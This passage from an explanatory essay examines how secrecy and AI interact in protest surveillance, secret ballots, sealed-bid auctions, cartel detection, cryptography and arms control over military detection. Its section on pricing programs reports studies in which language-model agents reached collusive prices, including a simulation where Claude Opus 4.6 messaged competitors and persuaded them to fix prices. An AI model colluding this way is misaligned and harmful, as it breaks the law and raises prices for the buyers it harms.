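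Activists can respond to surveillance by hiding their identities while still showing their numbers. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, a February 2026 analysis from the Austrian research institute oiip, calls this "self-shielded" protest. It suggests that this could become an effective alternative to mass demonstrations, but that surveillance could instead give governments a lasting advantage. A thousand people in masks can show that opposition is widespread, although their phones may still identify them. People in small groups have fewer others to hide among. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), a study of people opposing an oil pipeline in Uganda, discusses earlier evidence that joining an organisation makes activists more visible but also teaches them how to avoid surveillance.

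### Identifying protesters and masked officers

Democracies now use facial recognition around protests too. British police first used it live at a protest on 16 May 2026, at an anti-immigration demonstration in London, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026). In the United States, Democracy Now!'s *ICE Agents Film Minnesota Protesters & Immigrants* (2026) reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers have a phone app that compares faces with 200 million government images. In July, the privacy group EPIC and people who observe ICE operations sued, alleging that the authorities had used facial recognition and other tools to stifle the observers, according to EPIC's *ICE Observers Sue Trump Administration, Alleging Surveillance And Retaliation* (2026).

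Citizens have also used AI to identify ICE officers, many of whom wear masks during arrests. Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist in the Netherlands, runs the website ICE List. Ng describes its method in *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?*, a 2025 report for Politico. An AI tool takes a frame from a video and guesses what the officer looks like without the mask. Skinner says this works if at least 35% of the face is visible. Volunteers then enter the generated face into a public face-search engine and check the matches in other ways before publishing a name.

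Skinner estimated that the group had identified at least 20 masked officials this way, but that about 60% of its searches led to the wrong person. At that rate, 20 correct matches would come with about 30 wrong ones. If the volunteers caught 90% of the mistakes, they would still publish the names of about three people who weren't the officers in the videos. ICE didn't comment on whether the published names were right.

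A leak yielded far more names than facial recognition. *Reverse Palantir* (Manríquez, 2026) reported that in January 2026, after an ICE agent shot a woman in Minneapolis, a government employee gave Skinner the details of about 4,500 immigration personnel. Until then, ICE List had about 2,000 names, collected over months. The whistleblower who exposed these colleagues was a hidden dissenter inside the government.

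ICE says that masks protect officers from harassment, while critics argue that people can't hold an unidentified officer to account. A federal judge blocked a California law against masks in early 2026, according to Black Enterprise's *Show Yourself! States Push To Ban Federal Agents, Local Police*. In lawsuits against other states, the federal government cited an art project that claimed to recognise ICE agents. *States Try to Unmask ICE Agents. Feds Are Fighting Back* (Park, 2026) reports that the project isn't a working identification tool. As with the detection of nuclear launchers, people respond to what they think a system can do.

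Brin might see ICE List as a step towards the city where citizens can watch the police. But Schneier's objection about unequal power still applies, because a protester can't arrest the officer in return. Publishing an officer's name can put the officer's family at risk without helping the person under arrest. It does most to reduce this inequality when a court or newspaper is willing to act on the name.

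### Why voters must not be able to prove their vote

An election with a secret ballot can reveal that most people oppose the government without exposing any of them, because it makes the vote totals public but keeps each person's vote secret.

Voters may tell anyone how they voted, but they must not be able to prove it. If they could, a vote buyer could pay for proof and an employer could demand it from every worker. Workers who refused would look as if they had voted against the employer's wishes, so secrecy protects voters who want it only if other voters can't give it up.

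An early version of *Land and Power*, by the economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson, explains how employers can sell their workers' votes to a party. It works when workers earn more than they could elsewhere, because they then have something to lose. Suppose a farm worker would lose 20 by being dismissed and values voting freely at 5. Let *a* be the chance of dismissal after voting against the landlord, and *b* the chance after voting as told. The worker obeys if

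20 × (*a* − *b*) > 5

If the landlord can see the vote and dismisses anyone who disobeys, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the worker obeys. If the ballot is secret, the landlord can't make dismissal depend on the vote, so *a* equals *b*, the left side is zero, and the worker votes freely.

Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958. Until then the parties had printed their own ballot papers, which made it easy for landowners to control how their workers voted. Many of these workers were *inquilinos*, who lived on the estate under long-term and often hereditary arrangements. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) found that before the reform, right-wing parties, which traditionally represented the landowners, had much more support in places where such arrangements were common. After the reform, the difference between these places and others disappeared.

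A follow-up paper, *Land and Politics*, found that the ballot reform lowered land prices by about 26% where these ties predominated. Buyers had apparently been paying for the workers' votes as well as the land. Prices may also have fallen because landowners began to fear land reform, but both the prices and the voting results fit the idea that landlords had lost control of valuable votes.

### Can AI see through the ballot?

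AI can predict votes from personal data, but this doesn't restore the landlord's old power. A prediction based on a worker's age, job and online posts stays the same whatever the worker marks on the ballot paper. In the formula, *a* and *b* remain equal, so the worker can still vote freely, even if the prediction is right 95% of the time.

An employer who uses software to identify and dismiss likely opposition voters gives other employees a reason to change the behaviour the software can observe, such as what they post, whom they meet and which causes they support. They could still vote as they liked, but would have more reason to hide their opinions before the election.

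Current models are much better at predicting totals than individual votes. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on descriptions of 3,880 Czech survey respondents, including their age, education, income and district. The combined predictions were close to the 2021 election results. But individual errors can cancel out in a total. If 60% of middle-aged men in a village vote for one party, a model that gives each of them a 60% chance of doing so will get the total right, but its best guess at each man's vote will be wrong 40% of the time.

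Neruda and colleagues describe their predictions about individuals as noisy and biased. Their models are now well out of date, but even a better model can't recover differences that the data doesn't contain. Support for the Czech party ANO, for instance, depends more on political cynicism than on standard demographics.

More personal data improves predictions of people's political opinions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trained models on Brazilians' stated preferences about policies from the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's other choices better than assuming they would always support their own side's proposals. But the participants had volunteered their political opinions, which a careful employee would not do. A much simpler clue is available in many American states, where the public voter register lists each person's party.

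Prediction is more dangerous when someone wants to keep opponents from voting. Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2025) point out in *Privacy Violations in Election Results* that in almost every American state, anyone can look up whether a person voted. A party could pay likely opponents to stay at home, then check that they didn't vote. The secret ballot doesn't protect against this, because the party doesn't need to see how anyone voted. Suppose it pays 100 people and its predictions are 70% accurate. It removes 70 opposing votes and 30 of its own, a net gain of 40. At 90% accuracy, the gain doubles to 80.

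Election results can also reveal votes directly. If everyone in a small group votes for the same candidate, anyone who knows who was in the group knows how they all voted. Suppose each of *N* voters independently has a 70% chance of choosing one candidate and a 30% chance of choosing the other. By a formula that Kuriwaki and colleagues give, the expected number of exposed voters is

*N* × (0.7^*N* + 0.3^*N*)

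For a group of five, this is about 0.85 voters. For a group of 22, it is less than 0.01.

Some American officials publish a record of every anonymous ballot so the public can check the count. Kuriwaki and colleagues studied how often this would reveal a person's vote, using the 2020 election in Maricopa County, Arizona, where about 2.1 million people voted. Publishing every ballot would have revealed at least one choice for 3,492 voters, or 0.17%. The county's normal results already did so for 1,088. Nearly half of the 3,492 had cast provisional ballots, which officials use when, for example, a voter's name is missing from the local list. Combining these ballots into larger groups would therefore remove much of the risk.

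The study deliberately left out voters who want to reveal their choice, though vote buyers depend on them. The Maricopa ballot had about 60 contests. A buyer could tell someone how to vote for president and give them an unusual pattern of choices to mark in 20 minor contests. With two options in each, there are about a million possible patterns, so the buyer could look for that pattern in the published records and pay when it appeared. Officials could prevent this by publishing the choices for each contest separately, in a different random order. The public could still recount every contest, but nobody could reassemble any voter's ballot.

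## Sealed bids and secret prices

A sealed bid, like a ballot, stays secret while people are choosing, but officials usually open it afterwards and announce the price. Secrecy before the deadline stops rivals from tailoring their offers to beat it. Secrecy after a sale can also help buyers, because it lets a member of a price-fixing cartel give a discount without the other members finding out. AI could weaken both protections by guessing bids before the deadline and spotting discounts after a sale.

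### A rival who knows your bid

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Imagine two collectors bidding for a painting. It is worth between $0 and $1 million to each of them, with every value equally likely, and neither knows the other's value. A collector who bid what the painting was worth to them would make no profit from winning, so both bid less.

If your rival bids half of what the painting is worth to them, a bid of *b* beats theirs with probability 2*b*, for any *b* up to ½. If the painting is worth *v* to you, your expected profit is

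(*v* − *b*) × 2*b*

This is highest when *b* is half of *v*. When both collectors bid half their value, neither can do better by changing their bid. The higher of the two values is ⅔ on average, so the seller expects to receive ½ × ⅔ = ⅓.

Now let the second collector infer the first one's bid exactly, and win by matching it. The second collector will do so whenever the painting is worth more to them than that bid. The first collector then wins with probability *b* instead of 2*b*, and has an expected profit of

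(*v* − *b*) × *b*

This is half as much as before at every possible bid, so the best bid is still half of *v*. Even a first collector who knows about the leak gains nothing by bidding differently.

If the painting is worth 0.8 to the first collector and 0.6 to the second, their ordinary bids would be 0.4 and 0.3, and the first would win. With the leak, the second bids 0.4 and takes the painting, although it is worth less to them. Such mistakes occur in a quarter of sales. The price is now always half the first collector's value, so it averages ¼.

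| Average result | Ordinary sealed bids | Second collector knows the first's bid |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's revenue | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| First collector's profit | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Second collector's profit | 0.167 | 0.292 |
| Total | 0.667 | 0.625 |

The second collector gains 0.125, which is less than the combined loss of the seller and the first collector. As with Hirshleifer's harvest forecast, the information is very profitable for the person who obtains it but creates nothing for the group.

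The harm comes from only one side knowing. In an open auction with rising bids, the price stops rising when the collector who values the painting less drops out. The average price is also ⅓, and the painting always goes to the collector who values it more.

The clearest evidence that software can predict competing bids comes from online advertising, where many exchanges sell each ad slot in a first-price auction. Advertisers' software learns from past auctions how likely each possible bid is to win, and lowers its offer accordingly. But the software learns only how rivals generally bid. The two collectors already know that much, because the rule of bidding half depends on knowing which values are likely. This kind of prediction lets a poorly informed bidder catch up with ordinary bidders, but it doesn't provide the information in the leak.

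To undermine the secrecy of a sealed bid, an AI system would have to estimate what a particular competitor will bid for a particular job. A road builder's past bids are often public, as are many clues to its current costs, such as job advertisements and other contracts it has won. The estimate wouldn't have to be exact. If a rival with costs of $900,000 can infer that the builder will bid between $970,000 and $1.03 million, it can bid just under $970,000 and be sure of beating the builder. There is little public evidence that AI can narrow down a live bid this much, though a firm that had managed it would have good reason to keep it secret.

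### The discount a cartel can't see

Once several firms have agreed to charge a high price, each can earn more by secretly charging a little less and taking the others' customers. George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that collusion is therefore mainly a problem of information. Firms will keep to the agreement only if the others are likely to catch them cheating.

A simple modern version of the argument shows how much the speed of detection matters. Let *n* equal firms share a total profit of 1 a month, so that each earns 1/*n*. A firm that secretly undercuts the rest takes the whole profit until they notice *T* months later. They then start a price war that leaves nobody with any profit. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next month's profit compared with this month's. Over the long run, the two choices are worth:

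staying loyal: (1/*n*) ÷ (1 − δ)

cheating: (1 − δ^*T*) ÷ (1 − δ)

The firm therefore stays loyal if

δ^*T* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

With three firms, the right-hand side is about 0.667. If δ is 0.9, the cartel survives when cheating is detected after three months (0.9³ = 0.729) but collapses when detection takes four (0.9⁴ = 0.656). If the firms could detect cheating after only one month, a cartel of as many as ten firms could survive.

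The delays depend heavily on δ, and a firm with a monthly δ of 0.9 is very impatient. At 0.99, three firms could keep colluding even if cheating took 40 months to discover. The model also assumes that a cheater captures the whole market at once, which would be hard to hide for even a week.

In Stigler's account, a firm that cheats on a cartel gives secret discounts to only a few customers. If each discount has a 1% chance of being discovered by a rival, giving it to 100 customers creates a 63% chance that at least one will be discovered, and giving it to 1,000 makes discovery almost certain. The cheater therefore favours a handful of large buyers, while small ones keep paying the cartel's price. Better detection would reduce the number of discounts a firm could risk. A firm willing to accept a 10% overall risk of discovery could give discounts to ten customers if each discount carried a 1%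 risk, but to only two if AI raised that risk to 5%.

Rivals can also infer a secret discount from the customers they lose, because a discount has to win some business to be worth giving. Suppose a firm with 100 regular customers normally loses about 10 a year. By chance, the number will often be between 7 and 13. If the firm loses 20, and most of them go to the same competitor, it has good reason to suspect a price cut.

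Stigler calculated how much business a cheater could take from one rival before the rival became suspicious. With two sellers, 100 buyers and 95% of customers returning, the limit was 3.1% of average sales. With 400 buyers, it fell to 1.5%, because a real shift is easier to distinguish from chance when there are more customers.

This test can wrongly implicate honest firms, because Stigler set the threshold for suspicion at a level that bad luck alone would reach about one time in ten. If the firms check ten times and the results are independent, an honest member has about a 65% chance of falling under suspicion at least once. False accusations can start price wars, which benefit buyers. An AI system that could distinguish a discount from bad luck would help a cartel avoid these price wars and catch cheats sooner.

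Buyers can make it harder for a cartel to enforce its prices. Stigler noted that they invent offers from other sellers to see whether a supplier will match them, and split their orders among several firms to obscure the pattern of their purchases. A government buying through public tenders usually can't do this. In Stigler's view, opening sealed bids publicly, with every bidder's name and price, is "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting". A cartel member that bids below the agreed price exposes itself the day the bids are opened. Public opening makes it harder for an official to favour a friend, but it also means a tender can protect bidders from each other before the deadline and then help a cartel discipline its members.

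### Concrete prices in Denmark

In 1993 the Danish competition authority tried to increase competition by ending this kind of secrecy. Producers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but gave individual customers confidential discounts, which averaged more than 25%. The authority decided to collect invoices from 18 plants in three regions and publish what each plant had actually charged for two grades of concrete. It hoped builders would use the figures to find cheaper suppliers.

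Prices went up instead. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*, report that the average price of the two grades rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by about 2%. The authority released its first figures, for January, on 8 April. Between April and July, prices at four plants serving Aarhus rose by 20 to 25%. These plants' prices had differed from their average by up to 30%, but they ended up within about 2 to 4% of it, and the largest discounts disappeared.

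The concrete market favours collusion. Concrete keeps for only about two hours in a mixer lorry, so a builder typically has fewer than five plants to choose from, and concrete of a given grade is the same from every plant. Before the authority published prices, a producer might never have learned about a competitor's discount. Publication made a discount given in January visible in April, which sharply reduced *T* in the model.

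Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations for the rise in concrete prices. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994. But production was still below its 1991 level, and the industry had used less than half its capacity in 1987, when it made over 50% more concrete than in 1994. Wages hardly changed and the price of cement fell, so costs can't easily explain the higher prices.

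The study doesn't compare these regions with any where the authority published nothing, and it has no figures from before January 1994 because the authority refused to share them. The differences between the three regions partly make up for these gaps. Around Aarhus, the published figures covered nearly the whole local market. In Copenhagen they covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland the plants were so far apart that they barely competed. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen and Northern Jutland than around Aarhus, as one would expect if publication caused the increase.

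In December 1996 the authority formally ended publication. It acknowledged that list prices and actual prices had moved closer together only because actual prices had risen.

The producers' own trade association probably could not have provided the same service. A firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them, so the others would not have trusted its reports. The authority solved this problem by checking invoices. With AI, firms might instead estimate a competitor's discounts from lost orders, lorry movements and customers' behaviour, without relying on anyone's honesty.

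### Programs that keep prices high

Economists first used programs much simpler than today's AI to test whether pricing software could learn to collude by itself. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let such programs compete in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices, recorded which ones earned the most after each combination of recent prices, and gradually settled on a strategy. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price, even though they could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

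When the researchers then forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and over several rounds both returned to the earlier high price. This retaliation matters more than the high price itself, because punishment holds Stigler's cartels together. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, more than any real shop could run on its customers.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, provides evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The study had no list of stations that used the software, so it inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to adjust its prices much more often. Adoption made no clear difference to the profit margins of stations with no nearby competitor. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had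 adopted the software. This pattern suggests weaker competition and not simply better management, though some stations may have been misclassified.

Language models can arrive at high prices without long practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices in competition with another copy of itself. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although their instructions did not mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. In their written plans, the models that charged more also expressed more concern about starting a price war.

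Later experiments let the models talk to each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Kushal Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could exchange messages, and that some models were more inclined to collude than others. In early 2026 the testing company Andon Labs told several models to make as much money as possible running competing vending machines in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its competitors and persuaded them to fix prices. Colluding through messages is how traditional cartels work, and it leaves written evidence.

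These studies support the claim that AI can sustain high prices, but they provide little evidence about whether it can uncover secret ones. Calvano's programs and Fish's models had access to their competitors' past prices, and German petrol stations have had to report theirs to a public database since 2013. In the model's terms, *T* was already close to its minimum, and the software made a response more likely. Markets with confidential discounts, like Danish concrete before 1994, would be a harder test. Shared pricing software of the kind at issue in the American RealPage case might not need to uncover secret prices at all, because landlords supplied their confidential rents to the same company.

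### Openness for buyers and investigators

Publishing prices often helps buyers, as the Danish authority expected. In 2015 Israel began requiring large supermarket chains to post the price of every item online. *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising* (Ater and Rigbi, 2023) found that prices fell by 4 to 5%. Newspapers and websites used the data to compare chains, and the cheaper chains advertised the results.

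Chile had the opposite experience after it put petrol prices online. Fernando Luco's *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (2019) found that stations' margins rose by about a tenth on average, and rose most where drivers rarely looked up prices. Buyers and sellers see the same prices, so the effect depends largely on who uses them. AI shopping assistants could therefore reduce the risk that publishing prices raises margins, by comparing prices for people who otherwise wouldn't. They would help less with concrete, because a builder who learns that all four nearby plants charge the same price can't switch to a cheaper one.

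Authorities can also use AI to find cartels. Firms that rig a tender usually choose the winner in advance, and the others submit losing bids to make it look competitive. Those bids often sit close together and somewhat above the winner's. Consider two invented tenders for the same road, in thousands of dollars:

| | Lowest bid | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | 920 | 1,000 | 1,060 | 1,140 |
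| Cartel | 1,100 | 1,140 | 1,150 | 1,160 |

The standard deviation is about 9% of the average bid in the first tender and 2% in the second. The cartel's lowest bid is also 40 below the next, while the losing bids are only 10 apart. One such tender does not prove collusion, since firms with similar costs will submit similar bids. This kind of statistical test, called a screen, becomes useful when the same firms produce the same pattern repeatedly.

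Martin Huber and David Imhof, in *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels* (2019), trained software on several such measures using Swiss construction tenders. It correctly classified more than 80% of tenders outside its training data. That accuracy is enough to choose which firms to investigate but far too low to convict them. If 50 tenders in 1,000 were rigged, software that classified both kinds with 80% accuracy would flag 40 rigged tenders and 190 honest ones. A cartel that knows about the screens can spread out its fake bids, though it then has to coordinate more and may leave other evidence.

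A screen needs detailed records of past bids, and the same records would help a cartel watch its members. An authority can avoid this conflict by collecting the data without publishing it. Denmark did something similar after its experiment failed. According to Albaek and colleagues, the authority stopped releasing prices but kept collecting them from the two largest concrete producers.

### An auction that nobody could read

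Even when bids are hidden from rivals, someone can still read them, such as an auctioneer or a government office. In 2008, Danish sugar-beet farmers used cryptography to hold an auction in which no single organisation could read the bids. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Peter Bogetoft and colleagues, 2009) describes the auction.

The farmers held contracts to supply Danisco, Denmark's only sugar processor. After the European Union cut its support for sugar, some wanted to give up growing beet and others wanted to expand, so they needed a way to trade the contracts. In an auction, each farmer would state how much they wanted to buy or sell at each possible price. But those bids would show how profitable the farm was, and Danisco could have used them when it next negotiated with the farmers. The farmers did not want Danisco to run the auction, and hiring an outside auctioneer would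 have been expensive.

The solution was to split each answer into meaningless pieces and send them to three computers. One belonged to Danisco, one to the growers' association and one to the researchers. A simplified example shows how computers can add up numbers that none of them knows. One farmer wants to sell 30 tonnes at a certain price and another wants to sell 20. Each picks two random numbers and chooses a third so that all three add up to the true quantity:

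| | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer | 45 | −62 | 47 | 30 |
| Second farmer | 11 | 80 | −71 | 20 |
| Sum | 56 | 18 | −24 | 50 |

Computer A receives 45 and 11, which reveal nothing about either farmer. But the three column sums add up to 50, the total on offer. The real system used a more complex form of splitting, which also let the computers compare total supply with total demand without revealing either. They repeated the comparison to find the price where the two matched, and published only that price. About 1,200 farmers took part.

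This protects the bids from a curious auctioneer, but any two of the three organisations could have combined their pieces and read every bid, so the farmers relied on their own association not to conspire with Danisco. The method also doesn't stop Danisco from learning what a bid would reveal in other ways, for example if AI can estimate a farm's profits from satellite images and crop prices.

In a very small auction, the published price could also reveal information about the bidders. If there were only two farmers, each could work out a good deal about the other from the price, but among 1,200 farmers, one bid has almost no effect on it.

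### Weaknesses that AI has found in cryptography

Such auctions stay private only if the codes protecting the messages are secure, and AI has become good at finding flaws in codes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model developed an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher. HAWK was one of the schemes under consideration for a new American standard meant to resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Experts had thought that breaking its smallest version would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, but the new attack needed about 2³⁸, roughly 67 million times fewer.

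HAWK is a signature scheme, so breaking it would not reveal a sealed bid. A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, whereas encryption hides its contents. Someone who could forge a supplier's signature might submit a ruinous bid in its name. They might also trick firms into sending their bids to a fake copy of the tender website, because browsers use signatures to check that a site is genuine. But they could not read bids that had already reached the real site.

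Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls it experimental, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that its designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic's announcement. Larger versions remained impractical to break. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored the lost security but made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. The review process served its purpose of finding weak schemes before anyone relied on them. Still, it is worrying that the model could so cheaply find something that specialists had missed. The work cost about $100,000, and the researcher guiding the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

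Anthropic's second result that July concerned AES, a cipher used worldwide to encrypt messages. The model sped up the best attack on a weakened version by a factor of 200 to 800. This version scrambles the data seven times instead of ten, and the attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so the attack poses no practical threat to sealed bids.

A discovery that Anthropic published on 30 November is more relevant to secret bids, because it concerns the mathematics behind ML-KEM, a new standard for agreeing on encryption keys. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). An unreleased Claude model found a new way for a quantum computer to attack problems of this type. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s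 Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers judged that using the attack on even the weakest version of the standard would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Older attacks would be faster, though they are also far too slow to be practical. Ryan (2026) also explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the result doesn't break the standards. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack but doesn't know whether they can make it practical.

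Two days later, American security agencies announced that AI companies had told them about something more serious, discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The new post-quantum standards are not affected. The companies have not published their methods or named the weak systems. They also have not said whether those systems encrypt messages or sign them, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the discoveries would expose a bid.

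*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to the US National Security Agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they are able to. This matters little for an ordinary bid, which the buyer will open within weeks, but a competitor who could read ten years of a firm's unpublished losing bids would see how the firm calculates its prices. The Danish farmers' bids are similarly exposed, because anyone who copied the encrypted pieces they sent in 2008 and later breaks the encryption could put the bids back together. Breaking a signature years later would not help a forger, because a signature only has to be secure until the buyer has checked it.

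CIRG recommends combining encryption schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them, and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace a broken scheme. These measures protect future messages, but they cannot protect a bid that somebody has already copied under weaker encryption.

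## Whether states can agree to limit military detection

A government can adopt encryption, decoys or quieter submarines on its own, and it could also ask its rival to limit the search for hidden forces. States have agreed to restrict many kinds of weapons, but no treaty has restricted the search for an opponent's missile submarines or mobile launchers.

### What a limit would have to cover

To hunt missile submarines, a navy needs sensors, software to interpret what they record, access to the right waters and a plan of attack. An agreement could restrict any of these, but each has other uses that governments don't want to give up.

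Stefanick distinguishes between tactical submarine hunting, which protects ships and ports from attack submarines, and strategic hunting, which threatens missile submarines. Navies use the same aircraft, microphones and attack submarines for both. Scientists also use some of these sensors. In the early 1990s the US Navy let biologists listen through SOSUS, its undersea microphone network, and they followed a single blue whale for 43 days. A radar satellite that could track missile launchers on land can also map floods and sea ice. Some military satellites and radars give early warning of an attack, and a government with poor warning is more likely to mistake a false alarm for a real attack.

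Data fusion software combines reports from many sensors into one picture. It could link sightings of the same launcher on different roads, but it also helps an air-defence crew avoid shooting down an airliner. This overlap between uses would also make it difficult to ban particular AI models. Once a model can pick out attack submarines from the noise of the sea, its owner may need only some recordings of missile submarines to make it recognise those too.

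A rule that kept anti-submarine forces out of certain waters would be easier to write. But China's missile submarines patrol the South China Sea, where the US Navy would also want to hunt Chinese attack submarines in a war over Taiwan.

A promise to give up attack plans is the easiest to make and the hardest to verify. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other. Neither government could verify that the other had changed its targets, and crews could have restored the old ones within minutes.

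### When governments can control dual-use technology

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have tried to explain why governments manage to limit some technologies with civilian uses but not others. They look at how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and how widely each country has built the technology into its armed forces and economy.

An agreement to limit a technology is easier to check when its military and civilian uses look different. A battleship has heavy guns and armour, so a spy can recognise one from outside the shipyard. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. The more widely a country uses the technology, the more an inspection reveals about its other activities. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft, while one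 in a drone factory may learn about dozens of other weapons and products.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. In five cases, the technology's military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart and it was in use almost everywhere: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

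The two difficulties arose together when the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites.

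A technology can also become easier to control. When the missile freeze talks failed in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets still shared boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, the space rockets had grown larger, and American analysts could easily tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe think this distinction contributed more to the agreements of the 1970s than better satellites did, although Vaynman's earlier work with Coe had emphasised the satellites.

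Sonar software was not among the 24 technologies, because the study left out anything that only supports a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe expected most such technology to be hard to control, but also thought states would gain little from limiting it. That fits detection poorly, since two nuclear rivals could gain a great deal from knowing that their retaliatory forces were safe. The theory also needs stretching, because the important line here often runs between two *military* uses. Applied this way, it gives roughly the following picture:

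| Capability | Can outsiders tell what it is for? | Who else uses it? | What might a treaty limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sonar software | No, because one program can find both kinds of submarine | The rest of the navy, fisheries, ocean science | Probably nothing |
| Radar satellites | Partly, because they can see the satellite but not how its owner uses the images | Armies, shipping firms, disaster agencies | The number in orbit |
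| Data fusion software | No, and it may leave no visible trace | Most of the armed forces and many businesses | Probably nothing |
| Seabed microphone arrays | Partly, because they can watch ships laying the cables | Ocean scientists, earthquake monitors | Where a country lays them |

Even a limit on radar satellites would be difficult, because it would have to include commercial ones such as ICEYE's.

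Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments facing such technology should regulate what states do with it. But other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. A rule against destroying a rival's missile submarines would be nearly worthless, because the victim might have nothing left to respond with. A rule against following those submarines in peacetime is more promising, since a government could discover a breach before any attack.

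### The treaty that limited missile defence

In the ABM Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, another capability that threatened each side's ability to retaliate. A defence that would fail against a full arsenal may look adequate against the warheads left after a first strike. If 50 warheads are left and the attacker's interceptors can stop 45 of them, only five arrive.

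The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. It banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.

Both governments accepted these limits partly because neither had a very effective defence. If each of 100 interceptors has a 70% chance of stopping one warhead, an attacker who wants 100 warheads to get through has to fire about 170. The extra 70 cost little because engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile. In 1969 the American defence programme survived in the Senate by a single vote. Soviet leaders also signed because they feared that American technology would overtake theirs.

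The treaty also limited sensors, which makes it especially relevant to detection. Interceptors need large radars to guide them, and a radar takes much longer to build than an interceptor. The negotiators therefore restricted powerful radars of the modern electronically steered type, with a few exceptions, to

average power (watts) × antenna area (square metres) ≤ 3,000,000

A radar with an antenna of 1,000 square metres could thus emit an average of up to 3,000 watts. New early-warning radars could be more powerful, but they had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards. There they could warn of an attack but were badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior.

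In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it would track spacecraft, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The dispute lasted six years even though anyone with a satellite could photograph the building, so a similar dispute about the purpose of a sonar program might never be settled.

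The Krasnoyarsk radar was slow to build, which gave the United States time to respond. Suppose a government needs three years to improve the way it hides its launchers. If its rival needs five years to deploy a satellite network and keeps the first year of work secret, the government has four years' warning, which is enough. If the rival only has to load a new tracking model onto computers that already receive the data, the warning may be less than a day. An agreement on detection would therefore work best if it limited the parts that take longest to deploy, such as satellites, seabed arrays and large fleets of drones.

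The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left in June 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and states such as North Korea. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. In 2018, though, he presented several new weapons, including Sarmat and Poseidon, as a response to it. The treaty had lasted 30 years and ended because one side wanted missile defenses against other adversaries. A limit on detection could fail for the same reason, since an American promise not to track Chinese launchers would still have to allow the United States to track North Korean ones.

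### Sanctuaries for submarines

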